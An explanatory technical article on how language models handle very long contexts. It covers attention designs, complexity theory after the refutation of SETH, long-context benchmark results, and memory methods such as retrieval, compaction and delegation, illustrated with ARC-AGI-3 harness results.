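Memory Sparse Attention does well as a search engine. On nine sets of questions, with collections of up to 10 million tokens, it averaged a score of 3.76, compared with 3.37 for the best conventional search system using the same small model and 3.58 for the best one using much larger models. However, it could search several times per question, while the conventional systems mostly searched once. The evidence for 100 million tokens is weaker because it comes from a single set of questions. On that set, the score fell by less than 9% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens.

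Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, says that its model handles 12 million tokens and that the computation for its selection step also grows only in proportion to length. Verdict reports that the data firm Appen tested the model and found near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens, along with coding scores close to those of the leading models. A former OpenAI researcher suspected that it was an existing open model with sparse attention added, and the company has admitted not training the model from scratch. That matters little to a customer if the model works. It matters more that nobody outside the company has confirmed how the computation for selection grows with length. Appen's retrieval results can't settle this, because a model whose selection step scores every token could find a planted sentence just as reliably, only more slowly.

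### Models with a memory of fixed size

Another family of designs gives up the growing cache altogether. Ordinary attention has to keep every key because it applies an exponential function to each match between a query and a key. Linear attention removes the exponential, which makes it possible to rearrange the sum:

Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = S q

Here vⱼkⱼᵀ is a table of each number in the value multiplied by each number in the key. With a head dimension of 128, it has 128 × 128 entries. The network adds each new token's table to a running total S, called the state, and then discards the key and the value. The state stays the same size, so each token takes the same time and memory to process, however long the text is.

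The price is that the stored values get mixed up. Suppose all keys have length 1 and the network looks up the value it stored under key kᵢ:

S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ · kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the right answer, and the second is interference from everything else. The interference is certain to be zero only if all the keys are at right angles to one another. A space with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys, so errors build up when more are stored.

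Newer designs have more control over what stays in the state. Mamba multiplies the old state by factors that depend on the current token, so the network can learn when to keep old information or let it fade. RWKV also lets old information decay. DeltaNet looks up the value already stored under a key and adds only the difference between it and the new value, so the old value doesn't linger.

No update rule can remove the limit completely, as a simple counting argument shows. A state of s bits can take 2ˢ different values. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ different texts of n tokens. Once

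n × log₂V > s

there are more texts than states, so at least two texts leave the model in exactly the same state. Whatever the user asks next, the model will treat the two texts identically, so it can't repeat both of them correctly. At most 2ˢ texts can be repeated without error, and for random text the chance of success is at most 2ˢ/Vⁿ. Each further token divides that chance by V. The argument applies to every memory of fixed size. Full attention escapes it because its cache grows with the text.

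In the example model with linear attention throughout, the state takes 168 megabytes, as much as the ordinary cache for 512 tokens. Those 1.3 billion bits could in principle store 78 million random tokens at 17.2 bits each, but real models lose details much earlier because they have to write and read the state with a few simple multiplications. The counting argument proves that a limit exists, but interference usually limits recall first. Whether either limit matters depends on the task, since writing a summary of a novel needs much less exact recall than finding one serial number in a parts catalogue.

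Hybrids combine the two kinds of layer. Typically, three of every four layers use linear attention to track the general course of the text, and the fourth uses full attention, which can look up exact tokens. Because the full-attention layers still keep a key and a value for every token, the counting argument doesn't apply to the whole model, and the cache and the quadratic work still grow, but about a quarter as fast as with full attention in every layer.

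Chen and colleagues argue that fixed-size states inevitably forget when a text becomes extremely long, and they report that hybrid models fail in their tests. But only one of the models they call hybrids, Qwen3-Next, is a hybrid. It scored almost perfectly on a retrieval test at 128,000 tokens and fell to 81% at a million. Qwen3-30B, which uses full attention throughout, had already dropped to 79% at 128,000. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about either kind of attention, and it doesn't show that fixed-size states caused Qwen3-Next's decline.

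Developers of open models have adopted nearly all of these designs. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, contrasts the uniform stack of layers in Llama 3 with newer models that mix shared heads, compression, sparse selection, linear attention and sliding windows. The catalogue of 102 models by Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, last updated in September 2026, includes examples of each:

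- Google's Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for every full one, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS alternates between the two.
- DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 use latent attention. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 add an indexer to it.
- Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear have three linear layers for every full one, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano relies mainly on Mamba layers.
- xLSTM is one of the few that do without attention entirely.

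The Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model but went back to full attention in M2. The leading American companies don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders don't know which of these methods they use.

### What the fall of a famous hypothesis changed

Sparse, windowed and linear attention all change what the network computes. Computer scientists have also asked whether a better algorithm could compute ordinary attention in far fewer than n² steps. Several theorems ruled this out if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was true, but in October 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be false.

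SETH is about satisfiability, a puzzle in logic. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The puzzle is whether any setting of the variables makes all the clauses true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to SETH, no method is much faster when clauses are long. For every ε above zero, there is some clause length at which the puzzle takes about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

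This puzzle is connected to attention through another one, called orthogonal vectors. There are two lists, each containing N rows of zeros and ones. Is there a row in the first list and a row in the second that never have a 1 in the same position? Trying all pairs takes N² comparisons. The article *puzzling evidence* (2015) explains how a satisfiability puzzle turns into this one, an observation by Ryan Williams:

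1. Split the variables into two halves. With 40 variables, each half has 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million.
2. For each setting, write a row with one position per clause. Enter 0 if the setting already makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a pair of rows that share no 1. In such a pair, at least one of the two settings satisfies each clause, so together they solve the puzzle.

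Each list has N = 2^(n/2) rows, so comparing all pairs again takes 2ⁿ steps. A method taking only N^(2−ε) steps would solve satisfiability in 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

Duman Keles and colleagues then showed that fast attention would solve orthogonal vectors. They use a closely related puzzle in which the aim is to find a pair of rows, a and b, with at least t ones in common. The rows of one list serve as queries and those of the other as keys. In the simplest version, which leaves out the step that makes the shares add up to 1, the output for row aᵢ is

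Yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(C × aᵢ · bⱼ)

If no pair reaches t, every output is at most n × exp(C(t−1)). If some pair does, at least one output is exp(Ct) or more. With C = 2 ln n, the second bound is n times the first, so checking the n outputs shows whether any pair reaches t. The proof also extends to standard attention, even when the method is allowed to be off by a fixed percentage.

Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the difficulty of computing attention depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. With a head dimension proportional to log n, a nearly linear method exists as long as these numbers stay well below √(log n), because attention then spreads fairly evenly over the text and simple polynomials can approximate it. Once the numbers reach about √(log n), attention can pick out one token among many, and if SETH holds, no method is substantially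 faster than n².

SETH fell when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster methods for satisfiability. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time for any fixed clause length as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two people who proposed the weaker hypothesis, told AFP that the research built on it "would not simply disappear", in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*.

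For attention, he is right so far. A fast method for attention would give a fast method for orthogonal vectors, which would give one for satisfiability. The refutation of SETH means fast satisfiability is no longer ruled out, but the proof that fast attention would solve orthogonal vectors quickly never depended on SETH. The refutation also doesn't supply a fast method for orthogonal vectors, because the conversion works only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors takes nearly N² steps remains open, and the best known method barely improves on trying all pairs (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*).

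The theorems on attention therefore still hold if they assume the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead of SETH. The conjecture is a weaker assumption, because SETH implies it and not the other way round. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) states that, under the conjecture, attention needs nearly n² steps for a text of length n whenever the head dimension grows with n, however slowly.

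The conjecture has less support than it had a year ago, though. It has lost the support of both SETH and the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which had supported the version with longer rows until Fischer (2026) refuted it in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. Fischer counts several central hypotheses that were refuted within weeks, each by an algebraic method. Brunner and colleagues propose an older hypothesis as a replacement. It restores support for many other results but is too weak to support this conjecture, because it doesn't rule out solving satisfiability in 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps.

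The orthogonal vectors conjecture still has some support. Brunner and colleagues mention a variant of SETH, for clauses of unlimited length, that is still open. Williams's conversion works for clauses of any length, so this variant still implies the conjecture for long rows. Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that one restricted kind of circuit can't do much better than trying all combinations. But such circuits can't even determine efficiently whether a long row contains an odd number of ones, so the proof gives little reason to think the conjecture will survive the algebraic methods that refuted the other hypotheses.

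If the conjecture is true, it also limits what Subquadratic can have achieved. A selection step that always found the best-matching token, with computation growing only in proportion to the text's length, would solve the orthogonal vectors problem faster than the conjecture allows. A step this fast must therefore miss the best match on some inputs. This need not trouble users, because the theorems concern the worst possible input, and ordinary documents may never come close to it. Sparse attention has always accepted occasional errors in return for speed, and SETH does not rule that out.

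Faster exact methods do exist when the head dimension is very small. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives one that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps for a text of n tokens and head dimension d. Huang and Chen have since improved this to n^(2−2/(k+1)), where k is half of d, rounded down. For two or three dimensions, the work grows almost in proportion to length. For the example model's 128 dimensions, the exponent is 1.97. At a million tokens, that would save about a third of the comparisons, but the formula leaves out additional factors that would probably cancel the gain.

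Refuting the orthogonal vectors conjecture might not help much more. In October, a new method solved 3SUM, another problem that had seemed to need n² steps, in n^1.9992 steps. For attention over a million tokens, that exponent would save about 1% of the comparisons.

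## How reliably models use a long context

A model with enough memory for a million tokens may still use them poorly. Its usable length, as opposed to its advertised window, is the length up to which it answers about as well as it does with a short text. Developers call the decline beyond that length "context rot". Usable length depends on the task. A model might find a name anywhere in a thousand pages but miscount how often two characters meet in two hundred pages.

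Advertised context windows now differ little among the leading models. AI Central's *The million token models* counts five models that reached a million tokens in one quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of that size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's strongest model, with up to 922,000 for the prompt and 128,000 for the answer. Meta advertises ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but in 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* judged Llama 4's huge window to be of little use except for simple word searches.

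### From finding one sentence to using the whole text

The simplest kind of test is called "needle in a haystack". A researcher plants one sentence in a long text, such as a locker code in a collection of gardening essays, and asks the model for the code. The question and the planted sentence share the word "locker", and nothing else in the essays is about lockers, so an attention head that matches identical words can do most of the retrieval. A word processor's search function could also find the sentence. A high score therefore shows little more than that the model can retrieve information from anywhere in the window.

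Telling similar items apart is harder. In an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model must return the second poem about tapirs from a long artificial conversation. A demanding version of this test, MRCR, contains eight such poems, so the model has to work out their order as well as find them.

A test can also remove the words that the question shares with the relevant passage, as NoLiMa did in 2025. Suppose a novel mentions that Marta's flat overlooks the Charles Bridge, and the question is which character lives in Prague. Early layers may add "Prague" to the vector for the bridge, much as Geva and colleagues observed with company names. But Prague is then only one of many associations in that vector, so it matches the question less strongly than the word "Prague" would.

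The most demanding tests require the model to combine information from all over the text. GraphWalks, for example, fills the context window with a list of links between points in a network. In the easier version, the model names every point that links directly to a given one, which takes a single search through the list. In the harder version, it follows the links outward from one point, so each search depends on the results of the one before, and small errors add up. A model that finds the right link 99% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 90% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy does so only about 60% of the time.

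### How open-weight models decline

Early tests found usable lengths far below the advertised ones. Models tended to overlook the middle of a text, a problem researchers named "lost in the middle". RULER added tasks such as following chains of references. Roig (2026) notes in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* that many models advertised as supporting 32,000 tokens performed poorly on RULER at that length. On HELMET, a set of tests from Princeton, most models similarly got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens, according to AI Central.

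Roig then tested 35 open-weight models, which processed 172 billion tokens in total. The software fills a database with invented facts and uses templates to turn them into documents, so every correct answer is known in advance and no model can have learned it in training. Some questions concern a single document, while others require counting, adding or comparing across many. A third group consists of trick questions, most of them about people or things that don't appear in the documents, so any specific answer must be made up.

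All 35 models took the test with 32,000 tokens of documents, and 26 also took it with 128,000. The median loss between the two lengths was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, 28.3 points. Every model lost accuracy except Llama 3.2 1B, which rose from a low 24.8% to 28.6%, a gain Roig puts down to noise. Eleven models also took the test with 200,000 tokens and scored an average of 23.9 points lower than with 32,000. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models.

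| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | not tested |

GLM 4.7 lost less than any other model except the 1B model up to 128,000 tokens, but it lost another 26 points by 200,000. A good result at one context length is therefore weak evidence of a good result at the next.

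When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, 19 of the 26 models invented answers to the trap questions more often. GLM 4.6 did so in 7% of cases at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. The ability to find facts was separate from the ability to recognize when there were none. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions.

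Some of the decline comes from the task getting bigger rather than from length itself, because a longer collection has more documents to count or add across. As the collection grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that span several documents. On questions about a single document, where the task stays nearly the same, it fell from 92.9% to 81.7%. That 11-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of length alone, though more documents also mean more places to find a similar but wrong fact.

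Roig suggests that a mixture of experts may help with long texts, because the performance of Qwen3 Next and another mixture-of-experts model had dropped least at 200,000 tokens. But nearly all of the eleven models use experts, including GLM 4.6, whose performance collapsed. Qwen3 Next is also a hybrid with mostly linear attention. Its good result counts against Chen and colleagues' view that such hybrids forget, at least at this length, though it doesn't prove that linear attention helps.

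### The leading models in 2026

In spring 2026, the leading commercial models had context windows of the same size but differed greatly in how well they used them. The table shows scores on the eight-needle version of MRCR. The first three scores come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the last two from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
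| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

AI Central gives slightly higher figures for Claude and Gemini, 78.3% and 26.3%, but the gap is just as wide.

OpenAI's models show that a context window can grow faster than a model's ability to use it. GPT-5.2 accepted only 256,000 tokens and scored nearly 100% on a four-needle version of the test up to that length, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* (December 2025). In March 2026, GPT-5.4 offered a window of a million tokens but failed most of the eight-needle test in the upper half of that window. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra closed most of this gap and also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, where GPT-5.6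 Sol had scored 91.5%.

A model that scores 96.3% can have little of the old weakness in the middle. If the needles lie throughout the conversation, a model that overlooked the middle third would miss roughly a third of them. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing difficulty. That seems about right for retrieval but is less certain for ordinary documents, because a developer can generate any number of practice conversations about tapirs, and a model could become very good at this exercise without becoming equally good at reading a court file.

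Models do worse when they have to connect what they find. The website Agentpedia reproduces GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5, but with fewer safeguards.) Each score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. With a full window of a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 for naming the points in a network that link to a given point, but 79.4 for following links outward, where one search depends on another. It scored 91.1 on the second task at 256,000 tokens. According to jc-aiwiki, the model ran at its highest effort setting, so it made these errors despite having plenty of opportunity to reason.

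GPT-6 Astra shows a similar difference. The software vendor Opper lists an independent score of 81% for "long-context reasoning", well below the model's retrieval scores. The tests may use texts of very different lengths, so the comparison is loose.

These figures are for the models just before the strongest current ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. OpenAI's table has no long-context scores for Anthropic's or Google's models, so it doesn't show whose models are ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, covers most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2, but none of those it lists is a long-context test, perhaps because retrieval scores near 100% no longer help to sell a model.

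Price is also a poor guide to usable length. OpenAI charges double for the input to GPT-6.2 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, even though the preceding model handled such prompts almost perfectly on the needle test. AI Central takes a flat price per token as a sign that a developer trusts its model with long prompts, but OpenAI's surcharge probably reflects the cost of memory and computation. Long prompts also delay the response. AI Central reports that a model can take more than two minutes to process a full window before it writes its first token.

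### How relevant text gets diluted

One cause of the decline is that attention shares add up to 1, so every irrelevant token takes a little of the total. Suppose one relevant token has a match score that is higher by a than the scores of n irrelevant tokens, which are all equal. Its share is then

share of the relevant token = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + n)

With an advantage of 10, eᵃ is about 22,000. The relevant token then gets a share of 0.96 among a thousand irrelevant tokens, but only 0.02 among a million, so the other 98% of the information comes from irrelevant text.

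The remedy is a larger advantage, and it doesn't have to be much larger. To give the relevant token a share of w, the network needs

a = ln n + ln(w ÷ (1 − w))

For a share of 0.96 among a million tokens, a must be 16.9 instead of 10, and each doubling of the text raises the required a by only 0.69. Because a match score is the product of a query and a key, the network could reach 16.9 by multiplying its queries by 1.7. But this makes attention more selective everywhere, which is a drawback for a head that needs to blend information from many tokens. The network also doesn't have to find everything in one step, since early layers can narrow down the text for later ones.

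Similar text interferes with retrieval far more than irrelevant text does. Suppose the right poem about tapirs has a score 10 above that of ordinary text but only 1 above that of the other seven tapir poems. If each poem counts as a single token, those seven reduce its share as much as 57,000 ordinary tokens would. With no other text in the window, the right poem would still get a share of only 0.28. This helps explain why a model can pass the single-needle test at a length where it fails with eight needles, and why adding more documents of the same kind, as Roig did, makes the task harder than adding filler does.

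### Too few long texts and unfamiliar distances

A network learns to produce large enough advantages only if training rewards them. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, point out that most training texts are short, so models mainly adapt to short texts. Models may also learn shortcuts, such as attending mostly to the beginning and the end. Collecting more books would help only partly, because even in a long novel the last page or two are usually enough to predict the next word, so the next-token penalty seldom depends on a detail from 300 pages earlier. Long tasks in reinforcement learning may provide a stronger incentive, because an agent that forgets an early instruction can fail the whole task.

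The third cause is the way models keep track of word order. Apart from the mask that hides later tokens, the attention formula contains nothing about position, so the last token would have the same set of words to draw on in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Most current models solve this with rotary position encoding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their rotation angles matters, and that difference depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The pairs rotate at different speeds, like the hands of a clock, so some register small distances and others large ones. Distances longer than any in training produce combinations of angles that the network hasn't learned to interpret. Developers therefore slow the rotations when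 they extend a context window, then train the model further on longer texts.

Wang and colleagues believe they have found this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with a window of 128,000 tokens. Its score on questions about texts stayed steady up to about 40% of that length, averaging 0.56 out of 1, then fell to 0.30 by 50%. They calculate that one rotation completes a full turn after 62,832 tokens, or 49% of the window, beyond which distant positions would look alike.

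The calculation doesn't support that explanation very well. If one hand of a clock returns to its starting point but the other hands point elsewhere, the clock still shows a different time. The paper's formula also multiplies the length of the turn by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the drop at 25,000 to 31,000 tokens, about half the length at which it occurred. The paper discusses dilution in theory but doesn't measure it. The experiment used different texts at each length, so the longer stories may have come with harder questions. It shows that one small model did badly on long texts, but it doesn't establish why.

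### A decline that training can reduce

DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same design, but V3.1's score falls less as the context grows, which suggests that attention itself doesn't cause most of the decline. DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 further, with a large additional amount of long text. In Roig's test, V3's score fell 11.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, to 68.6%, whereas V3.1's fell 5.0 points, to 90.5%. The extra training improved V3.1 on shorter texts as well, so long documents can't account for all of the improvement.

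The rise from 36.6% to 96.3% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra is larger but harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have changed the attention mechanism as well as the training. It still shows that large language models do not inherently fail at a million tokens.

Any particular model with full attention will still fail to single out a relevant token if the text is long enough, because the numbers in a network have a finite size and no attention head can give a token an unlimited advantage. If the largest advantage a head can produce is a, the relevant token gets less than half of the attention once there are more than eᵃ equally scored competitors. That length grows exponentially with a. An advantage of 20 would be enough for 485 million irrelevant tokens, hundreds of times more than today's windows hold. At a million tokens, near-duplicates and gaps in training are much more likely causes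 of failure.

That argument applies to finding a token, but not to the long chains of searches in GraphWalks, where models still lose accuracy as the text grows. The loss is getting smaller here too. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 17.8 points on the harder task and the stronger Mythos 5 by 11.7. The best current models can probably find one clause in a million tokens of contracts reliably, but they will likely miss some if asked for every contradiction between those contracts. Having the model compare a few contracts at a time would work better for that.

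## Notes, search and summaries outside the context window

A model that compares contracts a few at a time needs somewhere to keep its findings while it reads the next batch. The harness can save them in files, but the system also needs a way to choose which text goes back into the context window. Methods for working within a fixed window differ mainly in how they choose that text, and each loses different information.

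### Search and notes

With retrieval, a search program divides documents into passages in advance. When a question comes up, it ranks the passages by how well they match the question and places the best few in the context window. Some programs match words, while others compare vectors that represent each passage's meaning. An agent can also search repeatedly. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) breaks such a search into rounds, each with a query, a ranked list of documents, and the agent's written reflections, which guide the next query.

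The model receives only the passages ranked highest in the search results, without the text around them. A search for "termination" may find the clause that lets a customer cancel a contract but miss an exception forty pages later about "ending the agreement". Nothing in the results shows that the exception exists. A misreading can also misdirect the whole search, because later queries build on earlier reflections.

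With notes, the model itself chooses what to keep. Anthropic points out, in introducing its work on agent memory, that Claude must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. An agent repairing a program might record that a fix worked but leave out the error message that led to it, then need that message two days later.

A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because the model may later treat an old guess as an established fact. The game-playing agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gets a short briefing that lists measured facts separately from guesses that it should check with one action. The briefing also gives the number of facts left out for lack of space, 40 in one example, so the model can tell the list is incomplete. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to organise Claude's stored memories and correct mistakes in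 them.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue. Rolling truncation, a simpler alternative, deletes the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This always loses the beginning, which may contain the instructions or the most important discovery. A summary can keep these, but it tends to lose exact numbers, failed attempts and the reasons for a decision.

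Summaries lose information because, as with memories of fixed size, many different histories must end up with the same summary. The losses add up with repetition, so a detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. And if a summary turns "the bug is probably in the parser" into "the bug is in the parser", the doubt is lost unless the harness keeps the original.

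The form of the shortened history also matters, because models imitate what is in their context. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, small open-weight models played games by writing Python code. To save space, the harness replaced code that had already run with short comments describing it. The models then wrote comments instead of code in 97.7% of turns and cleared none of 97 levels. This happened in only two test runs, and stronger models may be less easily misled.

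Developers have to revisit such methods with each new model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early near its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, which made the resets unnecessary.

### Searching a long input with code

In a recursive language model, the harness stores the long input as a variable in a Python session and initially gives the model little more than the input's length. The model then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and count things. When a piece must be interpreted, not just searched, the code calls a language model on that piece alone and saves the answer in another variable. That call can divide its piece further, which is why the method is called recursive.

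Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 emails complain about late deliveries. The code can call a model on each email and add up the answers, so no model needs all the emails in its window, and the addition is exact. But if, to save money, the main model first selects only emails that contain the word "late", it will miss complaints such as "I'm still waiting for my parcel". Each call also processes only one email, so two complaints about the same order count twice unless the code checks for duplicates.

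Agents can search their own past in the same way. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports on a prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and colleagues that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. The agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) can call functions that read any recorded attempt at a game level and reconstruct the game's state at a given step. *Tycho* (2026) also provides a lasting record of game states and changes, which it contrasts with a "lossy transcript". An agent with a full record can check a doubtful note against what happened, but after compaction it can do so only if the harness has kept the original history.

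### Delegation

An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic gives each subagent separate tools and instructions and lets it follow its own line of search. This works best when a question splits into independent parts. The coordinating agent usually receives only a report, without the evidence behind it, and may miss a connection between two subagents' findings that neither of them could see. Subagents can also make incompatible assumptions about how their parts will fit together.

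Software projects are well suited to this approach. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the core of the Linux operating system. At roughly ten tokens a line, the finished code alone would fill a million-token window.

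Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* summarises a much larger project, which Anthropic described in November 2026. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

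No agent could have held that project's whole history in its context window. Testing made up for some of the lost information. If 1% of 1,000 pieces of work are faulty, the system contains ten faults, but a compiler rejects many mismatched parts, and a test shows whether the disk driver saves a file. A team of agents writing a history of the Ottoman Empire would have no comparable way to check whether its chapters agree.

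Delegation also requires a capable model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* let its small models create subagents, but they never used them productively.

### Learning a game without instructions

These projects show that agents can work far beyond one context window, but they used different models, tasks and harnesses, so we can't tell from them how much a better memory adds. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, allows a cleaner comparison because the same models have played it with different kinds of memory.

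François Chollet introduced the first test in the series, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. GPT-3 solved no tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. Later that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice tasks.

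ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that take more reasoning steps. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task. In December 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% and the best entry in the annual competition 24%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Four competition teams also passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, and the winner scored 91.25%.

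ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers checked that a million random moves wouldn't beat any level after the first. Most games take people only a few minutes.

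The score depends on the number of actions:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human benchmark is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. Using fewer actions than the human benchmark doesn't raise the score further, and reasoning between actions doesn't count as an action. Squaring the ratio greatly lowers the scores of inefficient models, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to solve the games. A model that solved every game with twice the human number of actions would score 25%.

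The Decoder reported that people solved all 135 games without instructions, while the best of the leading models in March scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. OpenAI later estimated from recorded games that the average human tester scored 48%, not 100%.

### What the harness threw away

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning to find out why the models did so badly. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The analysis attributed these results to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

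The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. When OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts, they too saw it spend a long time on every move and make little progress. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

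The harness also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids. By the fiftieth move, the start of the game had been deleted.

OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and using compaction instead of truncation. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. (The 7.8% comes from games that the foundation doesn't publish, so 13.3% is the right starting point.) In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the new settings.

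The result casts doubt on what the May recordings could show about the models themselves, because a player that keeps losing the reasoning behind a rule makes many of the same mistakes as one that never learns the rule.

### How much retained reasoning adds

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. With its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's software features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

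| Model | Standard harness or earlier official one | Reasoning retained, history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. For the three newer models, ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the higher scores, and Faisal gives the Standard scores from the foundation's announcement of 4 December.

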